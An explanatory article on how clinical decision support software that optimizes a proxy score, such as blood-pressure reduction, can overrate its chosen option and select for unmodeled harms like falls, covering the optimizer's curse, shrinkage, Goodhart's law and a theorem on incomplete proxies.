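# How optimization selects for unmodeled harms in clinical decision support

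## What clinical decision support optimizes, and what it leaves out

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients a recommendation, risk estimate, alert or treatment plan for a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) traces the first computer-based systems to the 1970s. Some programs apply rules that experts wrote, and others learn patterns from patient records. By 2017, about 40% of US hospitals had advanced decision support.

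Many clinical decision support programs score each drug, dose or patient and put the best score first. No score covers everything that happens to a patient afterwards. For example, a program that ranks drugs by how far they lower blood pressure may leave out the falls they cause. A clinician could allow for this omission if every drug carried the same risk of falls, but the risk may well differ from drug to drug, and ranking by score could then favor the drugs that cause the most falls.

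### What each kind of system scores, and who chooses

Alerts are among the most widespread forms of decision support. When a clinician orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows a warning if a rule matches. The score may be a yes or no, or a severity grade with a cut-off above which the warning interrupts the clinician's work. The clinician can still go ahead with the order. Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013) report in *On the alert* that clinicians override a large proportion of alerts in most systems, if not all.

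A risk score estimates the probability of some outcome, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. It scores patients rather than treatments. Selection begins when a protocol sets a threshold. It may, for example, reserve a drug or a nurse's time for patients above a certain risk. Whoever writes the protocol then makes that choice in advance for everyone it covers.

Treatment-planning software searches among a very large number of options. In radiotherapy, which destroys tumours with beams of radiation, the software adjusts the shape and intensity of the beams to minimize the sum of penalties for too little dose in the tumour and too much dose in the organs that the planning team has outlined. A specialist sets the penalties beforehand, and a physician approves the plan.

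Other systems learn a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for each outcome and is trained to maximize the total over time. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that recommends one, two or three blood-pressure drugs based on the patient's current condition. Such a system selects a treatment at each visit, and the clinician accepts or refuses it.

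Language models also answer medical questions from clinicians and patients. Their developers train them to predict text, and then usually to produce answers that score well with human raters or an automatic check. Neither score necessarily reflects what later happened to any patient. The model produces one of many possible answers, and the reader decides whether to act on it.

US regulation of clinical decision support depends partly on whether the clinician or the software makes the choice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a March presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software is not legally a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must give a health professional information and options without replacing the professional's judgment, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each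 recommendation. A ranked list of options qualifies, although the ranking is already a selection by score. Software that offers a single option does not strictly qualify, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Faruq and Deoras also warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows when time is short. A clinician who is formally free to choose may therefore mostly follow the software. The guidance covers only tools for health professionals, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), so it does not cover software that patients consult on their own.

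### Predicting an outcome and choosing by the prediction

A prediction affects a patient only when somebody acts on it. A simple threshold can turn a risk score into a treatment policy. If f(x) is the predicted probability of an outcome for a patient with characteristics x, the policy could be to treat whenever f(x) is greater than a threshold λ. We cannot judge whether that policy is good from the accuracy of f alone.

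van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical case. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so the model directs treatment towards patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained from it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy goes up.

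The same paper works out when this happens in a simplified setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. Accuracy here means discrimination, or how reliably the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good outlook, a rise in discrimination goes with harm. If they used to treat no one and now treat those at high risk, a fall in discrimination goes with benefit, because the treatment prevents some of the bad outcomes that the model predicted. The paper also examines calibration, the match between predicted and observed frequencies. A model that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision.

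*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting what would happen to the patient under each treatment, then picking the treatment with the best expected outcome. This deals with the radiotherapy mistake, but the choice can still be unsafe in other respects. The software compares several estimates and takes the most favorable, and those estimates may be wrong or may cover only one of the outcomes that matter to the patient.

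There are also practical reasons to keep the two steps apart. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares two ways of building a system that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. Training the model without the decision-maker's priorities and then applying them to its predictions worked better than building them into the training, even when performance was measured by those same priorities.

### Objectives, proxies and unmodeled harms

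A recommender is any decision support system that compares options and suggests one or a few. Its objective is the quantity its designers built it to maximize or minimize.

*Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model* (Hu, Huerta et al., 2023) describes a recommender built from the records of 42,752 patients at Boston Medical Center. For each of seven classes of blood-pressure drug, the program finds similar patients who took that class and averages their systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) 90 to 180 days later. It uses that average as its prediction for the new patient, and the objective is to make the predicted pressure as low as possible.

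Doctors lower blood pressure to prevent strokes and heart attacks, so blood pressure is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Other proxies in health care can be much less closely tied to their goals, as when a program uses the cost of a patient's care to represent the patient's need. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

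An unmodeled harm is a harm to patients that a system's objective does not count. Falls are unmodeled if a recommender's objective has no term for them, even if the hospital logs every fall on its wards. The same harm can be unmodeled in one system and counted in another. *Causal Deep Neural Network-Based Model for First-Line Hypertension Management* (Herzog, Ilan Ber and colleagues, 2023) defines success as controlled blood pressure without moderate or severe adverse effects. *Translating clinical trial results into personalized recommendations* (Dagan, Cohen-Stavi and colleagues, 2019) weighs the benefits of intensive blood-pressure treatment against its harms, and lets people's views of how bad each outcome is affect the result.

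Some programs fall in between, using rules to exclude known dangers that the score leaves out. Hu and colleagues added safety rules to their program, such as no beta-blockers for a patient with a pulse under 60. Clinicians still rejected 43 of the 350 recommendations they reviewed. In 19 of these, the program had cut a combination of drugs down to one. The others involved drugs that patients may take for a second reason, such as a beta-blocker for an irregular heartbeat, or contraindications that the program had missed.

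Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches and selects by score. It increases with more options, a longer search or a stricter cut-off. In the Boston program, the designers control it almost directly by setting a number, ξ. The program recommends drug class m with a probability proportional to e^(−ξŷ), where ŷ is the predicted systolic blood pressure on that class. When ξ is zero, every class is equally likely. As ξ grows, the program comes to recommend the class with the lowest prediction almost every time. Hu and colleagues preferred some randomness, partly because always taking the lowest prediction could let errors in the predictions mislead clinicians.

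### Why outcomes get left out

Software can't learn from harms that nobody records, such as when an elderly patient falls in the kitchen, bruises a hip and tells nobody. Even large studies count only the more serious harms. *Correction* (Sheppard, Koshiaris and colleagues, 2026), an amended analysis of blood-pressure treatment in 3.8 million people, counted a fall only when it was the primary diagnosis for a hospital admission. The amendment was needed because a data management error had dropped some falls from the original dataset.

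Other harms appear too late for short trials to detect. *Blood pressure-lowering efficacy of antihypertensive drugs and their combinations* (2025) pools 484 trials into a model that estimates how much any combination of the main drug classes lowers blood pressure. The trials followed patients for an average of 8.6 weeks, but acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can occur years after a patient starts treatment. Sheppard and colleagues estimate that treatment leads to one extra hospital admission for acute kidney injury for every 174 patients treated for five years, and one for every 64 treated for ten.

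A harm can also be recorded by a different institution from the one that prescribed the treatment. Fujiwara, Koshiaris and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between falls and other serious adverse events and antihypertensive medication*, studied people with and without dementia in the UK. They found the prescriptions in general practitioners' records but needed hospital admissions and death certificates to identify the falls. A recommender that learned from the practice records alone could miss many of them. One that learned only from hospital records could miss gout, another side effect of antihypertensive drugs, because usually only the general practitioner records it.

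Treatment can sometimes harm a patient other than the one receiving it. A broad-spectrum antibiotic, one that kills many kinds of bacteria, may cure an infection quickly but leave behind resistant bacteria that then infect someone else on the ward. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, all of which concern only the patient being treated. An objective that counts only that patient's recovery leaves out the infections of others.

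The last difficulty is working out whether a treatment caused a harm. In Sheppard and colleagues' data, people on blood-pressure drugs went to hospital after falls at nearly twice the rate of people not on them. But the people on the drugs were about six years older on average, and 2.8% of them had heart failure, compared with 0.4% of the others. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the excess shrank from 93% to 10%. For fractures, a 45% excess disappeared. This is confounding, a false link between treatment and outcome caused by something that affects both, such as how ill the patient was. Designers who distrust such an unstable figure may well leave it out. Deaths and length of stay are easy to count, but Coleman and colleagues point out that both depend on much besides the quality of prescribing.

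### An invented example: twenty blood-pressure regimens

A hypothetical clinic treats older patients for high blood pressure. Its software compares 20 regimens that guidelines permit, each a drug or a combination of drugs at a fixed dose. For each regimen, it estimates from the records of similar patients how far systolic pressure will fall over six months. Those records cover thousands of patients for some regimens but only a few dozen for others. The software recommends the regimen with the largest estimated reduction, and the clinician normally prescribes it. Each regimen also causes some falls, and the number may differ between regimens, but the software's objective does not count them.

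Twenty is a modest number compared with the 57 single drugs at standard dose and 189 two-drug combinations graded in the 2025 analysis of 484 trials. Omitting falls also matters at this age. For people aged 80 to 89, Sheppard and colleagues estimate one serious fall for every 53 patients treated for five years, and one major cardiovascular event prevented for every 38. Those figures compare treatment with no treatment, so they don't measure how much one regimen differs from another.

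The hypothesis is that optimizing harder for a score that omits a harm produces recommendations that cause more of that harm. In the clinic, patients given the best-scoring of the 20 regimens would fall more often than patients given one of the 20 at random, or the best of a random five. This is a stronger claim than the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. Under the optimizer's curse, blood pressure control could be worse than estimated without any extra falls. The hypothesis would be wrong for this clinic if a regimen's score were unrelated to how many falls it causes, or if the best-scoring regimens caused fewer.

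## Why the option with the best estimate is usually overrated

Because of the optimizer's curse, the software in the hypothetical clinic will on average overrate the regimen it recommends, even if its estimates for the 20 regimens are not generally too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that researchers have rediscovered the effect several times, and relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

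### Smith and Winkler's result

Suppose there are n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ, where higher is better. In the clinic, μᵢ is the average fall in blood pressure that regimen i would produce. Nobody knows these values, so the software uses estimates, V₁ to Vₙ. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the clinic could collect its data many times, the average of each Vᵢ would approach μᵢ.

The software chooses the option with the largest estimate. Call this option k, and call the option that is truly best b. Then Vₖ is at least as large as V_b, because the software chose the largest estimate, and μ_b is at least as large as μₖ, because b is truly best. It follows that

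Vₖ − μₖ ≥ V_b − μₖ ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left-hand side is the error in the chosen option's estimate. The right-hand side is the error for option b, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on the data. So the error for the chosen option averages zero or more. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives this proof. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average error is zero only when the software is certain to choose the best option. Otherwise, the software overestimates the chosen option on average.

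Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the chosen option looks better than it is. Across all cases, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

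The overestimate grows with the number of options. If F(v) is the chance that a single estimate is below v, the chance that all n estimates are below v is F(v)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the largest estimate, which we can use to calculate its average. The table also converts the averages into blood pressure for a clinic whose estimates each have a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate's error) of 3 mmHg.

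| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations | With a standard error of 3 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 mmHg |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 mmHg |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 mmHg |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 mmHg |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 mmHg |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 mmHg |

The growth slows down. Going from one option to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, but going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64.

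### When the overestimate is smaller

Overestimation is worst when the options are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, the software will usually choose it, and the estimate of an option that would have come first anyway is hardly biased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the estimates. The figures they published in 2006 were too low because of an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. At Δ = 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and the software chooses the best option 73% of the time. At Δ = 2, the average overestimate is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the software chooses the best option 92% of the time. The overestimate therefore shrinks much more slowly as Δ grows than the original article suggested. Ben-Haim's notes still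 reproduce the old figures.

The overestimate is also smaller when the options share some of their error. In a trial that compares several drugs with one control group, the control patients may happen to do badly, which makes every drug look better by the same amount and so cannot affect which drug comes first. If all the groups are the same size, the shared control group accounts for half the variance of each comparison, and the overestimate for the best of three equal drugs falls from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* reports simulations of trials that drop some treatments partway through. The shared control group reduced the bias, which was small unless the trial had six or more treatment groups.

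### Why rarely used treatments come first too often

So far every estimate has been equally precise, but estimates from patient records rarely are, because doctors prescribe some treatments far more often than others. The standard error of an average is the spread of outcomes among patients divided by the square root of the number of patients, so a regimen with a hundredth of the patients has ten times the standard error.

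Suppose the clinic's 20 regimens all work equally well and patients' responses have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. Nineteen of the regimens have 3,600 patients each, which gives a standard error of 0.25 mmHg. The last has only 36 patients and a standard error of 2.5 mmHg. If all 20 estimates were equally precise, each regimen would come first 5% of the time. Instead, the regimen with 36 patients comes first about 43% of the time, and when it does, its estimate is 2.3 mmHg too high on average. Its estimate is just as likely to be much too low, but then the software recommends another regimen and the error has no effect.

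Even if the rare regimen lowered blood pressure by 1 mmHg less than the others, the software would still recommend it about 28% of the time. If its estimate were based on 3,600 patients, it would almost never come first. A noisy estimate gives a regimen this advantage only when it has several competitors. If there are only two regimens and they are equally good, each comes first half the time, however noisy one of the estimates is.

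A similar problem arises when researchers rank treatments using network meta-analysis, which combines many trials. They often calculate each treatment's probability of being the best. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking on that probability alone, because it can rank treatments with little evidence too high. Noisy estimates may also partly explain why some learned policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, favor treatments that doctors rarely gave.

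### Shrinking estimates toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how much the true values of such options vary. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and an option's estimate V has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given V, is proportional to

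exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The first factor gets smaller as μ moves away from the prior mean, and the second gets smaller as μ moves away from the estimate. Their product is largest where

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ².

Solving for μ gives the shrunken estimate:

μ̂ = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The product of two normal curves is also a normal curve, so its peak is its mean, and μ̂ is the average true value of options with this estimate and this precision. A precise estimate has a weight w close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one has a weight close to 0 and moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

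Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. This happens, for example, when the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, option A has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.25.

| | Estimate | Error variance | Weight w | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2.0 | 4 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Option B | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.96 |

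A has the higher raw estimate, but B is the better choice. Under these assumptions, there is about a 71% chance that B is truly better. A would be the better choice only if its raw estimate were above 4.8.

If the prior and the error variances are right, choosing the option with the largest shrunken estimate removes the curse. Each shrunken estimate is already the average true value given all the data, and the choice depends only on those data, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information about its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this and also proves that ranking by shrunken estimates gives better choices on average than ranking by raw ones, unless the two methods always agree.

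The formula also gives the share of an apparent advantage that is real. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, w is 0.5, and on average half of the chosen option's lead over the prior mean is real and half is error. Comparing more options increases both halves, so a longer search finds better regimens but also overestimates them by more.

### What shrinkage needs

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the designers set the prior variance at 16 instead of 1, the shrunken estimates become 1.60 for A and 1.18 for B, and the software recommends A again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people tend to choose priors that are too wide because they are unsure, which leaves some of the bias in place.

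Designers also have to know how large the errors are. If they believed A's error variance was 0.5 when it was really 4, they would shrink A only to 1.33 and still choose it over B. This is a serious problem with patient records, because a standard error calculated from the number of patients covers chance variation between patients but not confounding. If doctors give a regimen mainly to healthier people, its estimate could be far too high. With thousands of patients, the standard error could still be tiny, and the formula would then barely shrink the estimate.

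One way to get a reasonable prior is to estimate it from past research. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) does this with 18,368 clinical trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Its method shrinks a trial result of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.7 to 0.24. The paper tests the method on simulated trials that resemble the real ones. Among the statistically significant results, the raw estimates overstated the size of the effect by 0.21 on average, in standardized units, while the shrunken estimates understated it by 0.01. Selecting results that pass a significance cut-off favors lucky errors in the same way as selecting the option with the best estimate.

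That test was somewhat favorable to shrinkage, because the simulated effects came from nearly the same distribution as the prior. Even so, the raw estimates were more accurate for treatments with large true effects. Similarly, in the simulations of multi-arm trials, shrinkage worked very well when all the treatments were equally effective, but it was more biased than the raw estimates when their effects differed widely. A designer who shrinks every estimate toward a common average may therefore underrate a truly exceptional treatment.

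### Whether the curse changes the choice

A common objection is that the optimizer's curse only makes people too hopeful about an option they were right to choose. Andrew Gelman takes roughly this view in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse*, which describes a decision-maker who picks the better-looking of two options for each of several groups and then averages the estimates for the chosen options. The average is too high, but the choices are not bad. A hospital could make the same mistake by estimating its software's value as the sum of the predicted benefits of every recommendation.

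*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses an identity to split the overestimate for the chosen option into two parts. Suppose the software estimates that its chosen regimen lowers blood pressure by 15 mmHg, when the true figure is 10 and the best regimen would have achieved 12. The estimate is 5 mmHg too high. The gap between the estimate and what the best regimen achieves accounts for 3 mmHg, and the other 2 mmHg is regret, the benefit patients lose because the software chose the wrong regimen. Correcting the estimate changes the regret only if it leads the software to choose a different regimen. In the paper's simulations, picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average was the best way to limit regret whenever the treatments really differed.

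The objection holds if the errors are independent and equally large, and if there is no prior reason to expect more from one option than another. Every estimate then has the same weight w, so shrinkage moves the estimates closer together without changing their order. In the example of options A and B, the errors differed in size, and the order changed. Readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the 2006 article, debated the same point, and one proposed a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest label happened to be 60, so a player who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

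Shared errors can also change how the options rank, even if every estimate is equally precise. Suppose three regimens have estimates of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the prior variance and each error variance are all 1. The first two regimens come from the same clinic, whose faulty blood pressure monitor gives them exactly the same error, while the third has an independent error. Two high results from one clinic suggest that the monitor is at fault, so Bayes' rule lowers those estimates more. The adjusted estimates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90, which makes the regimen with the lowest raw estimate the best choice.

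An inflated estimate can lead to a bad decision even when the ranking is sound. Suppose the clinic changes a patient's regimen only if the new one's estimated benefit is at least 5 mmHg greater, to justify the side effects and trouble of switching. The software compares 20 alternatives, each with a standard error of 3 mmHg, and all of them are in fact exactly as good as the current regimen, whose effect the clinic knows precisely. The best-looking alternative will pass the 5 mmHg test about 62% of the time, so most patients would switch and accept the side effects for no benefit.

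### What more data can and cannot fix

More data reduces this kind of error. Quadrupling the number of patients halves every standard error, which also halves the overestimate for a set of equally good regimens. The software could also choose a regimen using one set of records and estimate its effect from a second, independent set, whose errors had no influence on the choice. That estimate is unbiased if the second set gives unbiased estimates for each regimen, but the choice is noisier because it uses only part of the data.

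Neither approach corrects a model that is systematically wrong. For example, a program might assume that a drug's effect rises steadily with age when it actually levels off at 70. However many records it had, the program would overestimate the drug's effect in the oldest patients and recommend it to them too often. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that such errors can produce a large imaginary benefit even with unlimited data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating. They also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to increase employment, in a setting where no assignment could do better than chance. The standard evaluation method still showed gains of about 60%.

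All these errors are in the quantity the software estimates. With enough data and a correct model, the clinic would know exactly how far each regimen lowers blood pressure, and the optimizer's curse would disappear. The software would still have no information about which regimens make patients fall.

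## When selection increases harms the objective does not count

Even if the hypothetical clinic knew exactly how much each of its 20 regimens lowers blood pressure, patients on the best-scoring regimen could still fall more often than patients on the others. Whether they do depends on how fall rates correlate with scores across the 20 regimens, which more blood pressure readings would not change.

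### The net value of the best-scoring regimen

Let each regimen's score, s, be the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average regimen. We measure harm from falls in the same units, so one unit of harm cancels one unit of benefit. Let b be the average rise in harm per unit of score. A regimen then causes b × s more harm than the average regimen, plus or minus a deviation unrelated to its score.

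If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 averages 1.87. This is the same number as in the optimizer's curse, but here it is a real benefit and not an error. The extra harm that comes with it averages 1.87b, so the net value, compared with a regimen picked at random, is

1.87 − 1.87b = 1.87(1 − b).

| Rise in harm per unit of score (b) | Net value, best of 5 | Net value, best of 20 | Net value, best of 100 |
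|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.50 |

When b is 0, patients on the top regimen fall no more often than average. When b is 0.5, the extra falls cancel half of the gain that the software reports, but the top regimen is still a good choice. When b is 1.2, the clinic would do better to pick a regimen at random, and comparing more regimens makes the result worse. When b is negative, the safest regimens tend to score best, and the benefit is larger than the software reports.

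So harder optimization causes more of the omitted harm whenever b is above 0, but it leaves patients worse off overall only when b is above 1.

The value of b depends partly on facts and partly on a judgment about what matters. Suppose the regimens' effects have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, and each extra mmHg of reduction comes with two extra falls a year per 1,000 patients. The top regimen then lowers blood pressure by 5.6 mmHg more than average and causes about 11 more falls a year per 1,000 patients. If the clinic judges that four extra falls a year per 1,000 patients would cancel the benefit of 1 mmHg, b is 2/4, or 0.5. If each extra mmHg came with 4.8 extra falls instead of two, b would be 1.2.

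b is the correlation between harm and score, multiplied by the spread of the harm and divided by the spread of the score. A net loss requires b to exceed 1. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the omitted harm must vary more between regimens than the score does, once the clinic has weighted both by importance. For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a harm with twice the spread of the score would give a b of 1.2. An omitted harm that is much the same for every regimen, or trivial compared with the benefit, cannot cause a net loss.

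Better data on blood pressure can increase the harm. If the errors in the estimates are as large as the real differences between regimens, the regimen with the best estimate has an average true score of 1.32 and carries extra harm of 1.32b. As the estimates improve, these figures rise to 1.87 and 1.87b. With b at 1.2, measuring blood pressure more accurately would increase the clinic's net loss from 0.26 to 0.37. Shrinkage doesn't help, because it corrects errors in the score and the score is now correct.

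Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general version of this calculation. They write a measure M as the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy, and allow the two parts to be correlated. If both are normally distributed, the average goal among options that score above a high cut-off m is close to m multiplied by

Cov(G, M) / Var(M),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. For the clinic, M is the score and G is the net value, and this ratio equals 1 − b. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which here means that b is below 0.5, so their result that the goal keeps rising does not cover the case of a net loss. They also show that the correlation between M and G among the options above the cut-off fades to zero as the cut-off rises, even while the average goal keeps improving. A weak link between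 score and outcome among the top few regimens is therefore no proof that selection has gone wrong.

### When the direction changes

With a constant b, more selection is either always better or always worse. Many discussions of over-optimization describe a different pattern, in which the true outcome improves for a while and then declines. This happens if each additional point of score adds more harm than the last. For example, if a regimen with a positive score of s causes harm of 0.3s², its net value is 0.76 at a score of 1.16 (the typical best of five), 0.82 at 1.87 (the typical best of 20) and 0.62 at 2.51 (the typical best of 100). Choosing from 20 regimens instead of five helps patients slightly, but choosing from 100 leaves them worse off than choosing from five.

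*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect proxy does not by itself determine the shape of the curve. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible shapes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The simplest harmless error it describes is a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. If every regimen caused the same number of falls, for example, the software would still choose the right one without counting them.

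### Goodhart's law and its variants

The idea that measures fail under pressure is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized this version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

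*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from blood-pressure treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for its error | The top regimen owes part of its score to lucky readings |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the measure and the goal are related differently | Lower pressure went with fewer strokes in past patients, but few of them had pressures as low as the new regimen produces |
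| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal | Patients rest for longer before each reading, so readings fall but strokes do not |
| Adversarial | Other people with their own aims respond to the measure | A clinic that earns a bonus for controlled blood pressure repeats each reading until one is low enough |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant, which includes the optimizer's curse, unavoidable for any inexact measure. The extremal variant can occur without noise. A model may be too simple, so that its errors appear only outside the usual range, or the underlying process may itself change beyond some point.

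Unmodeled harm does not fit neatly into any one of the four types of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy, but if harm rises with the score at a constant rate b, that relationship does not collapse. If b is 1.2, the score was a bad guide from the start, and it does more damage the more strongly the clinic selects on it. If harm rises more steeply at high scores, the effect is extremal.

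Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. A powerful search for options that score high on a proxy tends to select those whose score most exceeds their true value. The excess may come from noise or from a mistake in what the proxy counts, such as an omitted harm.

### A theorem about shared resources

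So far, b could have been anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, identify circumstances in which optimization is bound to work against whatever the objective omits. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Several features describe the state of the world, and the true value rises with every one of them.
- Raising any feature uses up some of a limited shared resource, and small trades between features are always possible.
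- Each feature has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and it always rises when one of those rises.
- The optimizer continues until the proxy is as high as the resource allows.

If the optimization settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it, which would free some of the resource without affecting the proxy, and use that resource to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

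A hospital ward could meet these assumptions if software allocated a fixed number of nursing hours. If the software's objective were the number of antibiotic doses given on time, full optimization would reassign to antibiotics all the time nurses spent turning bedridden patients to prevent pressure sores. But once every dose is on time, taking more minutes no longer raises the score, so the fourth assumption fails. Radiation dose is another possible shared resource, because a treatment plan can spare one organ by sending more dose through its neighbors.

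The clinic with 20 regimens does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because its options are few and fixed and it cannot make small trades between blood pressure and falls. One regimen might be best on both. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a positive b here, and only data on falls could show one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an ignored feature at its floor is not necessarily a disaster. Their main result applies when, for any level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, optimizing any such incomplete proxy can drive the true value below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an ignored feature is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at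 least one incomplete proxy.

Selection can increase harms the objective does not count because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true value gained by spending a little more of the resource on it. As a feature grows, its sensitivity typically falls, so trades that were worthwhile at first become poor ones. They illustrate this with an online content recommender whose true value depends on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. In their simulation, the proxy could count only two of the four, and whichever two they chose, the true value eventually fell below its starting level.

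### Neth's critique

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when they are harmful. His main example has two features, x and y, and a true value of x + y. The shared resource limits them to combinations where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and neither can go below zero. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only x pushes y down to zero and x up to about 4.25, so the true value ends at 4.25.

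Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. From x = 3 and y = 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but from x = 2 and y = 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether the true value falls or rises. It guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor at zero stops the decline too early for that.

The table follows one possible route from x = 3 and y = 3, on which the optimizer uses up the spare resource before lowering y.

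| | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resource used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y lowered by 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y lowered by 2 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, but each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. On a similar route from x = 2 and y = 2, the true value would pass through 6 before dropping to 4.25. Full optimization can therefore lose most of the available gain even when it ends above the starting point.

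Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes reasonable ways of valuing outcomes, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. A health scale from 0 to 1 has such a limit, yet optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm on it. Neth shows this by mapping x + y onto a scale between 0 and 1. The states keep the same order and the proxy still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness no longer holds.

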